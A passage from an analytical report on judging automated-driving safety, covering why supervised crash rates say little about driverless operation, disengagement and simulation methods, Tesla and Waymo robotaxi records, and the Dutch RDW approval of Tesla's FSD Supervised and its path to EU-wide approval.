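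8. **Look for deaths and serious injuries separately.** If there are too few to judge, the claim should be limited to less severe crashes.
9. **Fix the reporting date in advance.** Tesla's European advantage was 3.5-fold in June, 5.2-fold in July and 4.1-fold in September, so a company free to choose its moment could have stopped in July.
10. **Let someone else repeat the calculation.** They need the individual crash records as well as the totals, because the totals don't reveal which collisions the company left out.

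## Why safety with a supervising driver does not show safety without one

The count of 12 Tesla collisions in 102 million km of European driving excludes those that supervising drivers prevented. A regulator considering the same software for a car with no driver has to estimate how many collisions the drivers prevented.

### The errors behind the crash rate

For a supervised car, roughly:

supervised crash rate = rate of crash-causing errors × share of those errors that the driver misses

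A crash-causing error is one that leads to a crash unless the driver corrects it, such as failing to brake for a stopped lorry. Suppose a supervised system crashes once every 5 million km and its drivers miss 1% of these errors. The system then makes 100 such errors every 5 million km, and its drivers correct 99 of them. Without a driver, all 100 would lead to crashes, an average of one every 50,000 km.

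The 1% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of errors drivers miss | Distance between crashes without a driver | Time between crashes at 15,000 km a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 km | 4 months |
| 1% | 50,000 km | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 500,000 km | 33 years |
| 50% | 2.5 million km | 167 years |

All four systems crash once every 5 million km under supervision. More driving would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but it would not show which row describes the system being tested. Although a good supervised record does little to show that the driver can be removed, a bad one is good evidence against removing the driver, because a system must make at least one error for every crash its errors cause.

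Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer collisions shows how much depends on the supervising driver. If system errors caused all 12 collisions, the software alone would match manual driving only if drivers were missing at least 24% of its errors (1 divided by 4.1). That is possible, since 28% of drivers in test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues crashed into an obstacle they were looking at. But those experiments staged only one kind of failure, and Tesla's collision figures don't measure what share of the software's errors its customers miss.

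The formula also leaves out crashes that no system error caused. At one crash every 5 million km, a fleet has 20 in 100 million km. Suppose nobody could have prevented ten of them, such as being hit from behind at a red light, and drivers caused two by intervening needlessly. That leaves eight from system errors. If drivers missed 1% of errors, there were 800, and removing the drivers would give 810 crashes, or one every 123,000 km. That rate is lower than the formula's one every 50,000 km, but still about 40 times the supervised rate. Removing the driver makes the car safer only when system errors are so rare that drivers cause more crashes by intervening needlessly than they prevent.

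The share of software errors that drivers miss also changes, and tends to rise as errors become rarer. A better driver-monitoring camera could lower that share enough to halve the crash rate with no change to the software, and a regulator might mistake this for progress towards driverless operation.

Some errors are also much easier for drivers to correct than others. Suppose that in 100 million km, a system makes ten sudden errors, such as swerving into the next lane, and drivers fail to correct five. It also makes 1,000 slow errors, such as heading towards a closed road, and drivers fail to correct one. If every uncorrected error causes a crash, the sudden errors cause five crashes with supervision and ten without, while the slow ones cause one with supervision and 1,000 without. Engineers who studied only the supervised crashes would probably work on the sudden errors.

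### Counting interventions

Every error that would cause a crash if uncorrected ends in either a crash or an intervention, in which the driver overrides or switches off the system. The number of such errors therefore cannot exceed the number of crashes and interventions combined. If a fleet's combined rate of crashes and interventions were lower than human drivers' crash rate, that would be strong evidence that the car could drive alone on the roads the fleet used, regardless of how attentive its drivers were.

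Most interventions by supervising drivers don't prevent a crash. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterScenes*, recorded a production car using assisted driving in Shanghai traffic. About 70 of their 1,190 episodes were takeovers. At the closest point, the median time to collision was 1 second in takeovers and 3 seconds in ordinary encounters, so drivers tended to intervene when the danger was greater. But some took over while they still had plenty of room, because they expected the situation to get worse. A count of takeovers therefore doesn't show how many prevented a crash and how many were precautions.

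California has the longest public record of interventions, which it calls disengagements. From 2014 it required companies to report them annually for test cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, a California DMV (2026) announcement, covers the year to November 2025. The reports exclude Level 2 systems, driving outside California and cars operating under deployment permits. Because of the last exclusion, a company's best cars can drop out of the statistics when they move from testing to deployment.

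The legal definition covered failures of the technology and occasions when safe operation required the driver to take "immediate" control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) criticises the law for not defining "immediate" or "safe operation". A company could therefore improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.

The figures can also get worse for harmless reasons. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported that the robotaxi developer Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and presented the drop as a reason to doubt the technology. Nuro's software may have deteriorated, but harder routes or more cautious test drivers could also explain the drop. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the data don't record the types of road, and that the technology can change even within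 a year.

In 2020, Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements meaningfully signal readiness for commercial service, and Waymo also rejected the metric (Claims Journal, 2020). Both companies had an interest in avoiding a public ranking, but they were right about the metric's weakness. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, that data a regulator collects for monitoring can be accurate and still be unfit for comparing systems.

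California abandoned disengagement reports in the rules it adopted in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" and included precautionary interventions. Companies must now report hard braking, and cases in which a test driver takes over when a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.

This filters out a lot of noise, but it may also exclude some of the evidence an assessor most needs when deciding whether to remove the driver. For example, if every part works but the car confidently misjudges a junction, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The driver's correction might then go unreported unless it involved hard braking.

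### Simulating what the driver prevented

A better way to use interventions is to work out what would have happened without them. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. The method has four steps:

1. Give the software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the operator took over, and let it continue driving in simulation.
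2. Check whether its path overlaps with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If it does, replace the recorded behaviour of the other road user with a model of how a person would respond, because the real person was reacting to what the operator did.
4. If the two still touch, estimate how serious the collision would have been.

The third step prevents false alarms. If the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator kept going, the car behind also keeps its speed in the recording. Replaying that car's motion unchanged would produce a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided by braking.

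Waymo's cars touched something 20 times, including once during a further 65,000 miles with no operator. In the simulations, another 27 contacts would have happened if operators had not prevented them, for a total of 47. Removing the operators would therefore have multiplied contacts by about 2.4. That is far less than the hundredfold increase in errors that a 1% miss rate would imply, largely because many of the contacts were other drivers rear-ending a Waymo, which an operator can do little to prevent.

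The operators mattered more in the serious cases. Five of the eight most severe outcomes, those with actual or expected airbag deployment, came from simulation, so a regulator looking only at real crashes would have missed them. Another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake in all eight.

In Waymo's study, Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements. Since 27 did lead to simulated contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in total, or about 4,400 per million miles. In California, the lowest rate any company reported for 2019 was 76 per million miles, according to *Safety Case Templates*. The roads differed, but much of the gap is probably because the study counted every disengagement, while California asked companies to report only some.

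A near miss in the simulations could have been a crash if the other driver had been looking at a phone. Waymo used one fixed response for each situation, though it acknowledged that a range of responses would be better. Its models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them. The study also covered too few miles to measure the rate of severe injuries.

Later work depends less on what a test driver did. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a test that puts the software in simulated conflicts and compares its collisions with those of a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This tests how well the car responds to other people's mistakes, including ones its test fleet never encountered, but doesn't show how often the car makes mistakes of its own.

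*TeraSim* (2025) instead simulates continuous traffic and counts the crashes. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles, compared with once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. In principle, a supervisor who prevented all but one in 2,200 of these crashes would bring the rate down to the human level. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the test left out sensor errors. The result also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

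### Running silently, and testing with fixed rules

A manufacturer can also run the system silently while a person drives. The software computes what it would do but does not control the car, so its mistakes put nobody at risk. It also runs in the fog and at the difficult junctions where owners would normally switch it off.

But the car follows the human's decisions, not the software's. Suppose a driver brakes for a stopped lorry while the silent system plans to continue at 100 km/h. A second later, the car has slowed down and the system is processing a different situation, so engineers can't tell whether it would have braked half a second after the human or not at all. A disagreement may also mean that the human was wrong. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the software had been driving, which raises the same problems as before.

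*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar trade-off. Waymo could replay old driving logs with new software on a huge scale. It also drove on public roads and simulated only what followed after an operator intervened. The second method is more credible because the software actually drives most of the way. Waymo used both methods and considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient alone.

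Fixed rules for test drivers make interventions easier to interpret. A manufacturer might tell drivers to intervene only if the car is about to break a listed traffic rule or come within a stated distance of another road user. It can then compare successive software releases on the same routes. Waiting until a crash is nearly unavoidable would give clearer data but would be reckless on a public road, so even under good rules drivers will sometimes intervene needlessly.

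Test drivers also differ from customers. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new rules, requires test drivers to have a good driving record and defensive-driver training. Waymo monitored its operators for drowsiness and restricted their phone use. Test drivers probably miss fewer errors than ordinary owners do. A low crash rate under their supervision is therefore even weaker evidence about the software, but their intervention logs are more useful.

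California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company can apply to test a car without one, and 25,000 miles before certain later changes to a driverless test programme. Even if a car makes no crash-causing errors in 50,000 miles, by the rule of three this only shows that it makes fewer than one every 16,700 miles, while human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 480,000 miles. Testing for the minimum distance can reveal a very unsafe system, but nearly all the evidence that a car is safe enough has to come from the safety case.

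### How companies removed the driver

Running a driverless service removes the need to estimate what a supervising driver prevented. It also exposes the public to whatever the earlier evidence missed, so the service should start in a small area.

Waymo took this approach in Phoenix. By early 2020, its service provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10% had nobody behind the wheel. The driverless cars kept to roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph and stopped operating in heavy rain and dust storms. Between January 2019 and September 2020, they drove 65,000 miles and had one collision, in which another car hit a Waymo from behind.

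According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo's reviews were most detailed when it was considering removing the operator. Waymo compared predicted collisions with human benchmarks and checked whether the car obeyed traffic rules and completed its trips. The car also needed backup braking and steering, because no human could take over after a failure. A supervised car without such backups could be unfit to drive alone even if its software were excellent.

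Waymo published its general method and a description of every contact, real and simulated, but not the thresholds a car had to pass. The 65,000 driverless miles were also far too few to measure a crash rate. The much stronger evidence from tens of millions of miles came after Waymo had removed the operators, so it based its first decision to remove them on simulation, testing and judgement.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring from the front of each car. The news site Electrek counted at least eight crashes by January 2026 and noted that Tesla had not disclosed how many more the monitors had prevented. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how many crashes the cars would have had without monitors.

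Tesla began offering rides in "a few" cars without monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Particle.news' *Tesla Begins Limited Austin Robotaxi Rides Without In‑Car Safety Drivers*, which summarises other outlets, mentions videos of Teslas with safety staff following these cars. If staff did follow them, some supervision continued, though a person in another car can't brake as quickly as one at the wheel. By June, the whole Austin fleet was operating without monitors, according to Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), a post by a company that sells Tesla accessories.

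In July, Tesla's head of AI said the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles*). The article doesn't define "notable". Even if the term covered every police-reported crash, an average human driver would have about a 45% chance of driving that far without one. The record is therefore consistent with anything from a very safe car to one somewhat worse than a human driver.

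*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already* (Loynds, 2026) reports that the Cybercab had eight crashes in the first two months after it entered service in September. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened during driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. The combined total gives neither a supervised nor an unsupervised crash rate.

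Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* says Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Tesla's mileage total from July predates the Cybercab service.

Some driving errors don't appear in crash statistics. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition includes three videos but cites no crashes, and NHTSA has not decided whether to grant it. If a supervising driver corrected this error by braking, it would not show up in the supervised crash rate.

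Remote staff make both companies' records harder to interpret. Waymo's 2020 account says its remote assistants could give the car information or tell it to pull over, but could not steer or brake it. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of Tesla, claims that NHTSA's crash reports show remote operators intervening five times. An assessor should count such help as it counts a driver's interventions, because a crash rate that depends on having one remote operator for every five cars may not hold with one for every 50.

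Carmakers with eyes-off approval made the driving task easier. Mercedes-Benz at first limited Drive Pilot to slow motorway traffic, which left far fewer possible errors and let the company test a larger share of them directly.

Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer gives its evidence to the approval authority, not to the public, so outsiders know what Drive Pilot had to do but can't compare its error rate with Waymo's or Tesla's. Approval for driving in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h is also weak evidence that a car that drives everywhere is safe, even if the same company sells both.

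### When a large supervised fleet would be enough

Tesla's supervised cars have driven more than 8 billion miles. If a car meets an overturned lorry once every million hours and averages 30 mph, that fleet has met about 270 of them, while the 6.1 million miles in Waymo's study would probably include none. No test programme with paid drivers can match the fleet's mileage, and its data should not be ignored.

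With the right data, the fleet could also show whether its software is ready to drive alone. Suppose supervised cars have 12 crashes in 100 million km, compared with 48 in manual driving, which is close to Tesla's European rates. Drivers intervene once every 1,000 km, or 100,000 times. Independent engineers choose 10,000 of these interventions at random and simulate what would have followed. They find that 20 would have ended in a crash:

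- 20 in 10,000 is 0.2%, or about 200 of the 100,000 interventions.
- Adding the 12 actual crashes gives 212 without a driver.
- That is 4.4 times as many as in manual driving, although the supervised cars had a quarter as many.

Allowing for luck in the sample, the ratio could be from about 2.8 to 6.7, so this car should keep its driver. If the engineers had found no crashes in the sample, the rule of three would have set an upper limit of 30 crashes for all the interventions. Adding the 12 actual crashes would have made 42, slightly below the 48 in manual driving. This would have been serious evidence that the car could match human drivers without supervision, and it would have come from journeys that customers were making anyway.

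The calculation works only if the manufacturer provides:

1. **A record of every correction.** This includes nudges of the wheel or accelerator that leave the system switched on.
2. **Sensor recordings from well before each correction.** The independent engineers must choose the sample.
3. **Data on where drivers did not use the system.** If they always switch it off before a certain junction, the fleet has no evidence about how it handles that junction.
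4. **Proof that the simulator is accurate.** Engineers can start it a few seconds before ordinary events in which nobody intervened, and check whether it predicts what actually happened.
5. **The same car.** The supervised cars need the sensors, backups and software version that the driverless ones will have.

The manufacturer should publish its predicted crash rate before starting a small driverless service. If it predicts one crash every 500,000 km and the cars have six in the first 500,000 km, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, and supervising drivers should return to the cars until the manufacturer can explain the error.

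## How the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch authority RDW gave Tesla's FSD Supervised a type approval valid only in the Netherlands. Drivers there could let the car steer, brake and accelerate on city streets and motorways, with their hands off the wheel but their eyes on the road. According to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, EU rules allowed hands-free driving only on motorways, so Tesla had applied for an exemption under Article 39. Ford had used the same article for BlueCruise, but only for motorways.

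Tesla submitted documents covering more than 400 requirements, according to Electrek (2026). The test programme included 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and more than 13,000 rides with customers.

The public can't see this file. Outsiders know about it mostly from RDW's short public statements, emails that journalists obtained through public-records requests, and other governments, some of which objected to the system before supporting it.

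### What RDW says it examined

RDW gave its fullest account in June, in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. It spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system.

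RDW can't have driven most of the 1.8 million km itself, since covering that distance in 3,000 hours would take an average speed of 600 km/h. At a more realistic 50 km/h, it would have driven 150,000 km, about a twelfth of the total. The rest presumably came from Tesla. RDW says it checked that Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

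Manufacturers normally supply most of the evidence, and a thousand runs should be plenty to check whether that evidence is believable. But RDW has not published how many runs the system failed, what counted as a failure, or who chose the scenarios.

RDW also compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. This avoids the main flaw in Tesla's American claims, which compare new Teslas with much older cars, though the drivers may still have differed. Tesla's own European study compared cars driven by its professional engineering drivers with cars driven by ordinary owners, according to a Reuters investigation of 7 October, republished by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Such a comparison attributes the trained drivers' skill to the software.

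Tesla's study also covered too few kilometres to compare crash rates, so it counted events such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and failure to indicate instead. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the study for Reuters. They thought hard braking could be a useful proxy for crash risk but honking and indicator use were poor ones. All seven said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

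RDW may have used better measures. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration has reviewed data from the Dutch assessment and told Reuters that they were "not the same as what Tesla publishes on its website". It has also told Norwegian drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do. This is some evidence that RDW did not simply accept Tesla's marketing, but it doesn't show what RDW measured.

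RDW also changed its conclusion, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe as" them in June. Neither version follows from a comparison with Teslas that lack the system, which, as RDW describes it, includes no other manufacturer's driver assistance. RDW attributes the system's safety to its strict monitoring of the driver. That is a reason to expect the system to be safe, but it doesn't measure how safe the system is.

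### What 1.8 million and 24 million kilometres can show

A test fleet that drives 1.8 million km will encounter most of the common faults. If the software makes a certain mistake once every 10,000 km, it should make it about 180 times over that distance. Even a fault that occurs once every 600,000 km has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, provided the fleet drives on the kinds of road where it occurs.

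Crashes are too rare for this distance to be very informative. By Tesla's count, its European customers have one collision about every 2.1 million km when driving manually, so they would average slightly less than one collision over the same distance. Even if the test fleet had no collisions, the true collision rate with the system could be three times the manual rate.

RDW reported a much larger figure after the approval. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Manually driven Teslas would have 11 or 12 collisions over that distance. If the supervised cars had none, that would be good evidence that they crashed less often, at least on the roads where their owners chose to use the system.

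But "relevant incidents" can't mean all collisions, because Tesla's figures for the Netherlands, described earlier, include three collisions outside motorways by 5 June, 12 days before RDW published its explanation. RDW may have had good reasons to disregard them, for example if other drivers caused them or nobody was hurt. Without a definition of "relevant", nobody else can calculate a crash rate from RDW's statement.

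By November, RDW's wording was narrower. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who manages type approvals at RDW, said no relevant incident since April had required RDW to intervene. TecStudio rightly notes that this doesn't mean there were no incidents.

The June figure also averages only about 600 km per car, or 12 hours of driving at 50 km/h, so most of these drivers were still new to the system. In the American study of Volvo drivers described earlier, people became much less attentive over about a month, so data from the same Tesla owners a year later would be more useful. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, which should help it detect such a decline, but it has not published the reports.

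Nor does the absence of deaths prove much. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths in 24 million km.

### A car that could exceed the speed limit by half

Five days after the Dutch approval, Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote in an email that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed the system to speed. He thought the rules should not permit it. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes this email and other correspondence between European regulators.

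Drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. Suppose a child runs into the road and a car doing 50 km/h can just stop in time. A car that starts braking at the same point from 75 km/h would hit the child at 56 km/h.

An authority that approves a system because it helps people drive safely should have a good reason to let it break the speed limit for them, even though drivers can speed in any car and RDW holds them responsible for what this one does. RDW has not published such a reason. Officials in other countries needed no confidential data or expensive testing to raise this objection, because they only had to learn that the setting existed.

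France, Germany and other countries pressed for changes. On 3 November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In the example above, the car would now start braking from 55 km/h and reach the child at 23 km/h. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's account of RDW's announcement.

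RDW approved a further update on 16 November, after checking it on a track and on public roads. Drivers must now keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The system warns inattentive drivers earlier and can penalise them more strictly for looking away during a manoeuvre. If the car exceeds the posted limit, an on-screen warning flashes red. *테슬라 FSD, 프랑스가 7월 거부 뒤 12월 찬성 선회…EU 승인까지 2개국 남았다*, by the Korean journalist 송 (2026), describes these changes.

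These are improvements, but a 10% cap on exceeding the speed limit works only if the car identifies the limit correctly. In September, Claims Journal reported that a Belgian safety group had found that the system often misread speed limits. If the system reads a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h one, the car can still drive at 55 km/h.

RDW did not amend the approval document for the November speed change, because it considered the original conditions still applied. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 10% maximum is now a condition of the approval or only a setting that Tesla could later ask to change.

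### Ice, phones and unfamiliar roads

In January, after seeing Tesla's winter demonstrations, Jukka Juhola, an official at Finland's transport agency, asked other regulators whether the company was really introducing hands-free driving "also on icy 80 km/h roads". Nordic officials also wondered how the system would deal with moose.

A car braking from 80 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop on dry tarmac, if it decelerates at 7 m/s². On ice, where it might manage only 1.5 m/s², it needs about 165 metres. A supervising driver who waits to see whether the car will brake for a moose may still have time to stop on the dry road but not on the icy one. RDW says it tested in extreme weather but doesn't say whether that included ice.

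Regulators who rode in the cars were often impressed. A Danish official, Frank Schack Rasmussen, wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch official praised the system's performance around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. These drives are evidence that the system can handle difficult traffic, but they are too short to show how often it fails. Even a system that made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km would probably complete an hour's demonstration without one.

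Finland's agency later said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but it remained concerned about steep, windy roads and about whether drivers could safely retake control after a sudden mistake. Finland still recognised the Dutch approval in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*).

In their emails, the regulators also mention ways drivers could get around features meant to stop them using phones. According to RDW, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns the driver, and temporarily disables the system if they keep ignoring the road. RDW says this makes it impossible to read a newspaper, for example.

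A phone is harder to detect than a newspaper, and in the Philadelphia crash Ford's camera could not have seen one held above the steering wheel. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council sent a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), asking how accurately Tesla's system detects an object in the driver's hand and how much hands-off driving slows reactions. The Council also asked whether RDW had tested the car at night and in other member states, and how it had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months.

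ETSC also raised two American defect investigations. One concerned Tesla's software failing to detect when glare or other problems had degraded its cameras, and the other traffic violations such as running red lights. RDW has said that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. That may be a fair reason not to assume that European cars have the same faults, but it also means Tesla can't use billions of American miles to show that the European version is safe.

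### Evidence that nobody else may see

ETSC first asked for evidence that the system makes roads safer than the automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that new European cars must already have. It cited American research that had found little evidence of such a benefit. When Reuters asked about the evidence in April, van Nieuwenhoven replied, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively."

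RDW told Reuters in August that it had an "obligation to protect manufacturer-specific information". Tesla had asked for secrecy throughout. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said Tesla could provide no more information until the matter was clear. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has not withheld anything at Tesla's request. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also cited trade secrets when they refused to release data on the system.

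Some secrecy is justified, because competitors could learn from Tesla's source code, its training data or a detailed account of how it recognises inattentive drivers. But they seem unlikely to gain much from knowing how many test runs the car failed, a list of the weather conditions, or RDW's definition of a relevant incident. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped develop European rules on automated driving, told Reuters that he saw no reason why details of the testing and the car's performance couldn't be public.

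Secrecy also does more harm with an exemption than with an ordinary approval. If a car passes UN Regulation 171, anyone can look up what it had to do. For this exemption, RDW decided what could replace the waived requirements, and the public knows neither the full list of replacements nor the results.

ETSC has therefore written to transport ministers asking them not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla has publicly answered ETSC's questions. This condition seems reasonable, though RDW could meet most of it by publishing a redacted summary of its tests.

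### Tesla's pressure on RDW

The October investigation drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership". The employee said Tesla's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether it met that date. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes several more exchanges.

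European manufacturers pay for RDW's work. In April 2025, RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work. Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and said it would not pay until it had an hour-by-hour account of every RDW employee's time on the project. It also objected to paying for five RDW employees to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward".

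Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough and that an RDW inspector did not need to travel to watch the tests. RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of Tesla's update process.

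Five experts on automated vehicle regulation reviewed the emails for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently" and that contact with them is a routine part of an assessment. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

A company may reasonably question a large bill, and an authority has to talk to the company whose car it is testing. Watching a test remotely may be adequate if the camera and data feed show everything that matters. The emails don't prove that RDW dropped a test the car would have failed, and RDW's 1,000 runs suggest that it did substantial work.

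The invitation to reduce the effort is harder to defend. The authority should decide how much testing it needs based on the system's risks, and the manufacturer's complaint about the price isn't evidence about those risks. Tesla could also have applied to another authority if RDW had been too demanding, so an authority that wants the work has a reason to be accommodating. RDW could answer this criticism by publishing its original test plan and a list of the tests it ran. Without both, outsiders can't tell whether it cut useful tests or only unnecessary travel.

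The update process also deserved more attention than the email suggests, because Tesla can change how every approved car behaves by sending it new software.

Tesla also pressured regulators publicly. At its annual shareholder meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk encouraged customers to press regulators for approval, and owners sent so many emails that a Norwegian official complained. Tesla's EU policy manager apologised and admitted that such emails "are usually not helpful for the approval process".

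In June, Kirkham and Mannes reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety statistics. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, then refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

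### From one country to the European Union

Four days after the Dutch approval, Tesla contacted Swedish officials, who had not yet seen any documentation. It also asked Estonia and Finland to recognise the approval. Lithuania and Estonia were among the first countries to recognise it. The EU's Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the committee's next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and that the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time.

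In October, Tesla changed the system's European name to Tesla Assisted Driving. Nordin had asked in January whether "Full Self-Driving" might mislead consumers. Van Nieuwenhoven said that RDW had not ordered the change and that Tesla had applied for it itself. But Tesla had an incentive, because Germany had said it would vote for approval if Tesla changed the name and limited speeding to 10%. Tesla has now done both. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, has said he supports EU-wide approval, but has also drawn attention to the speed problem.

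France took longer to persuade. In July its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused to support the system in its existing form because of speeding and weak driver monitoring. His ministry began its own tests on public roads in September. On 4 December he announced that France would vote in favour, as reported in Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

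That brings the number of supporting states to 13: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland, Italy and France. The first 11 have approved the system or recognised the Dutch approval. Accounts differ on whether Italy has formally done so or has only said it supports the system. France has so far promised only its vote.

Approval takes 15 states that together have 65% of the EU's population. The 13 states have about 44%, so adding two small countries would not be enough. Germany would bring the total to about 62%, and any one of Spain, Poland or Romania could then supply the rest. Without Germany, adding both Spain and Poland would leave the total just short of 65%.

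The vote may not happen on 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must make safety-related changes before it can receive EU-wide approval. If member states reject the system, the existing national approvals will lapse.

France did its own road tests, but many other regulators are relying heavily on RDW's work, as the approval system allows. The 13 supporting states therefore did not all assess safety independently. If RDW made a mistake, the regulators relying on its work may all have accepted it.

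### What the approval supports

| Matter | What outsiders can check | What remains confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The 10% maximum and the default of zero | RDW's reasons for first accepting 50% |
| Driver attention | RDW's description of the monitoring, and how the car responds in use | How often it misses a phone or an inattentive driver |
| Protection equal to the waived rules | RDW's conclusion and an outline of its method | The full list of exemptions, the measures and the results |
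| Roads across the EU | Officials' impressions and the fact that France ran tests | Results by country, at night and on ice |
| Safety after approval | The reporting schedule and occasional totals | The monthly reports and the definition of a relevant incident |

RDW has demonstrably examined the system, tested it on the road and imposed more frequent reporting. Anyone with a suitable Tesla can also check that the speed setting now stops at 10%. But Article 39's central requirement is that the system protect people at least as well as the waived rules, and the evidence for that is in the confidential file. Tesla may well have met this requirement, but the public has only RDW's word for it, and the speed setting is a reason to want more evidence.

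RDW approved a car that needs a driver, and it stresses that the car is not self-driving. Its main argument for the system's safety is that the car monitors the driver closely. Even if RDW is right about everything, that argument does not apply to a car in which nobody has to watch the road.

The 24 million km don't fill this gap, because neither RDW nor Tesla has published how often Dutch drivers intervened, or what would have happened if they hadn't.

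Tesla plans to seek European approval for driverless robotaxis next, according to Reuters. To get it, Tesla will have to show what the car does when nobody corrects it, including after a computer or brake fails.

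## Monitoring systems after approval

Since approving Tesla's system, RDW has had to judge it mainly by what happens on Dutch roads, and it gets most of that information from Tesla. Most regulators are in a similar position once a car is on sale. They need to hear about serious crashes quickly, and to know whether the system was driving, which software it was running and how far the cars have driven.

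### The American reporting order

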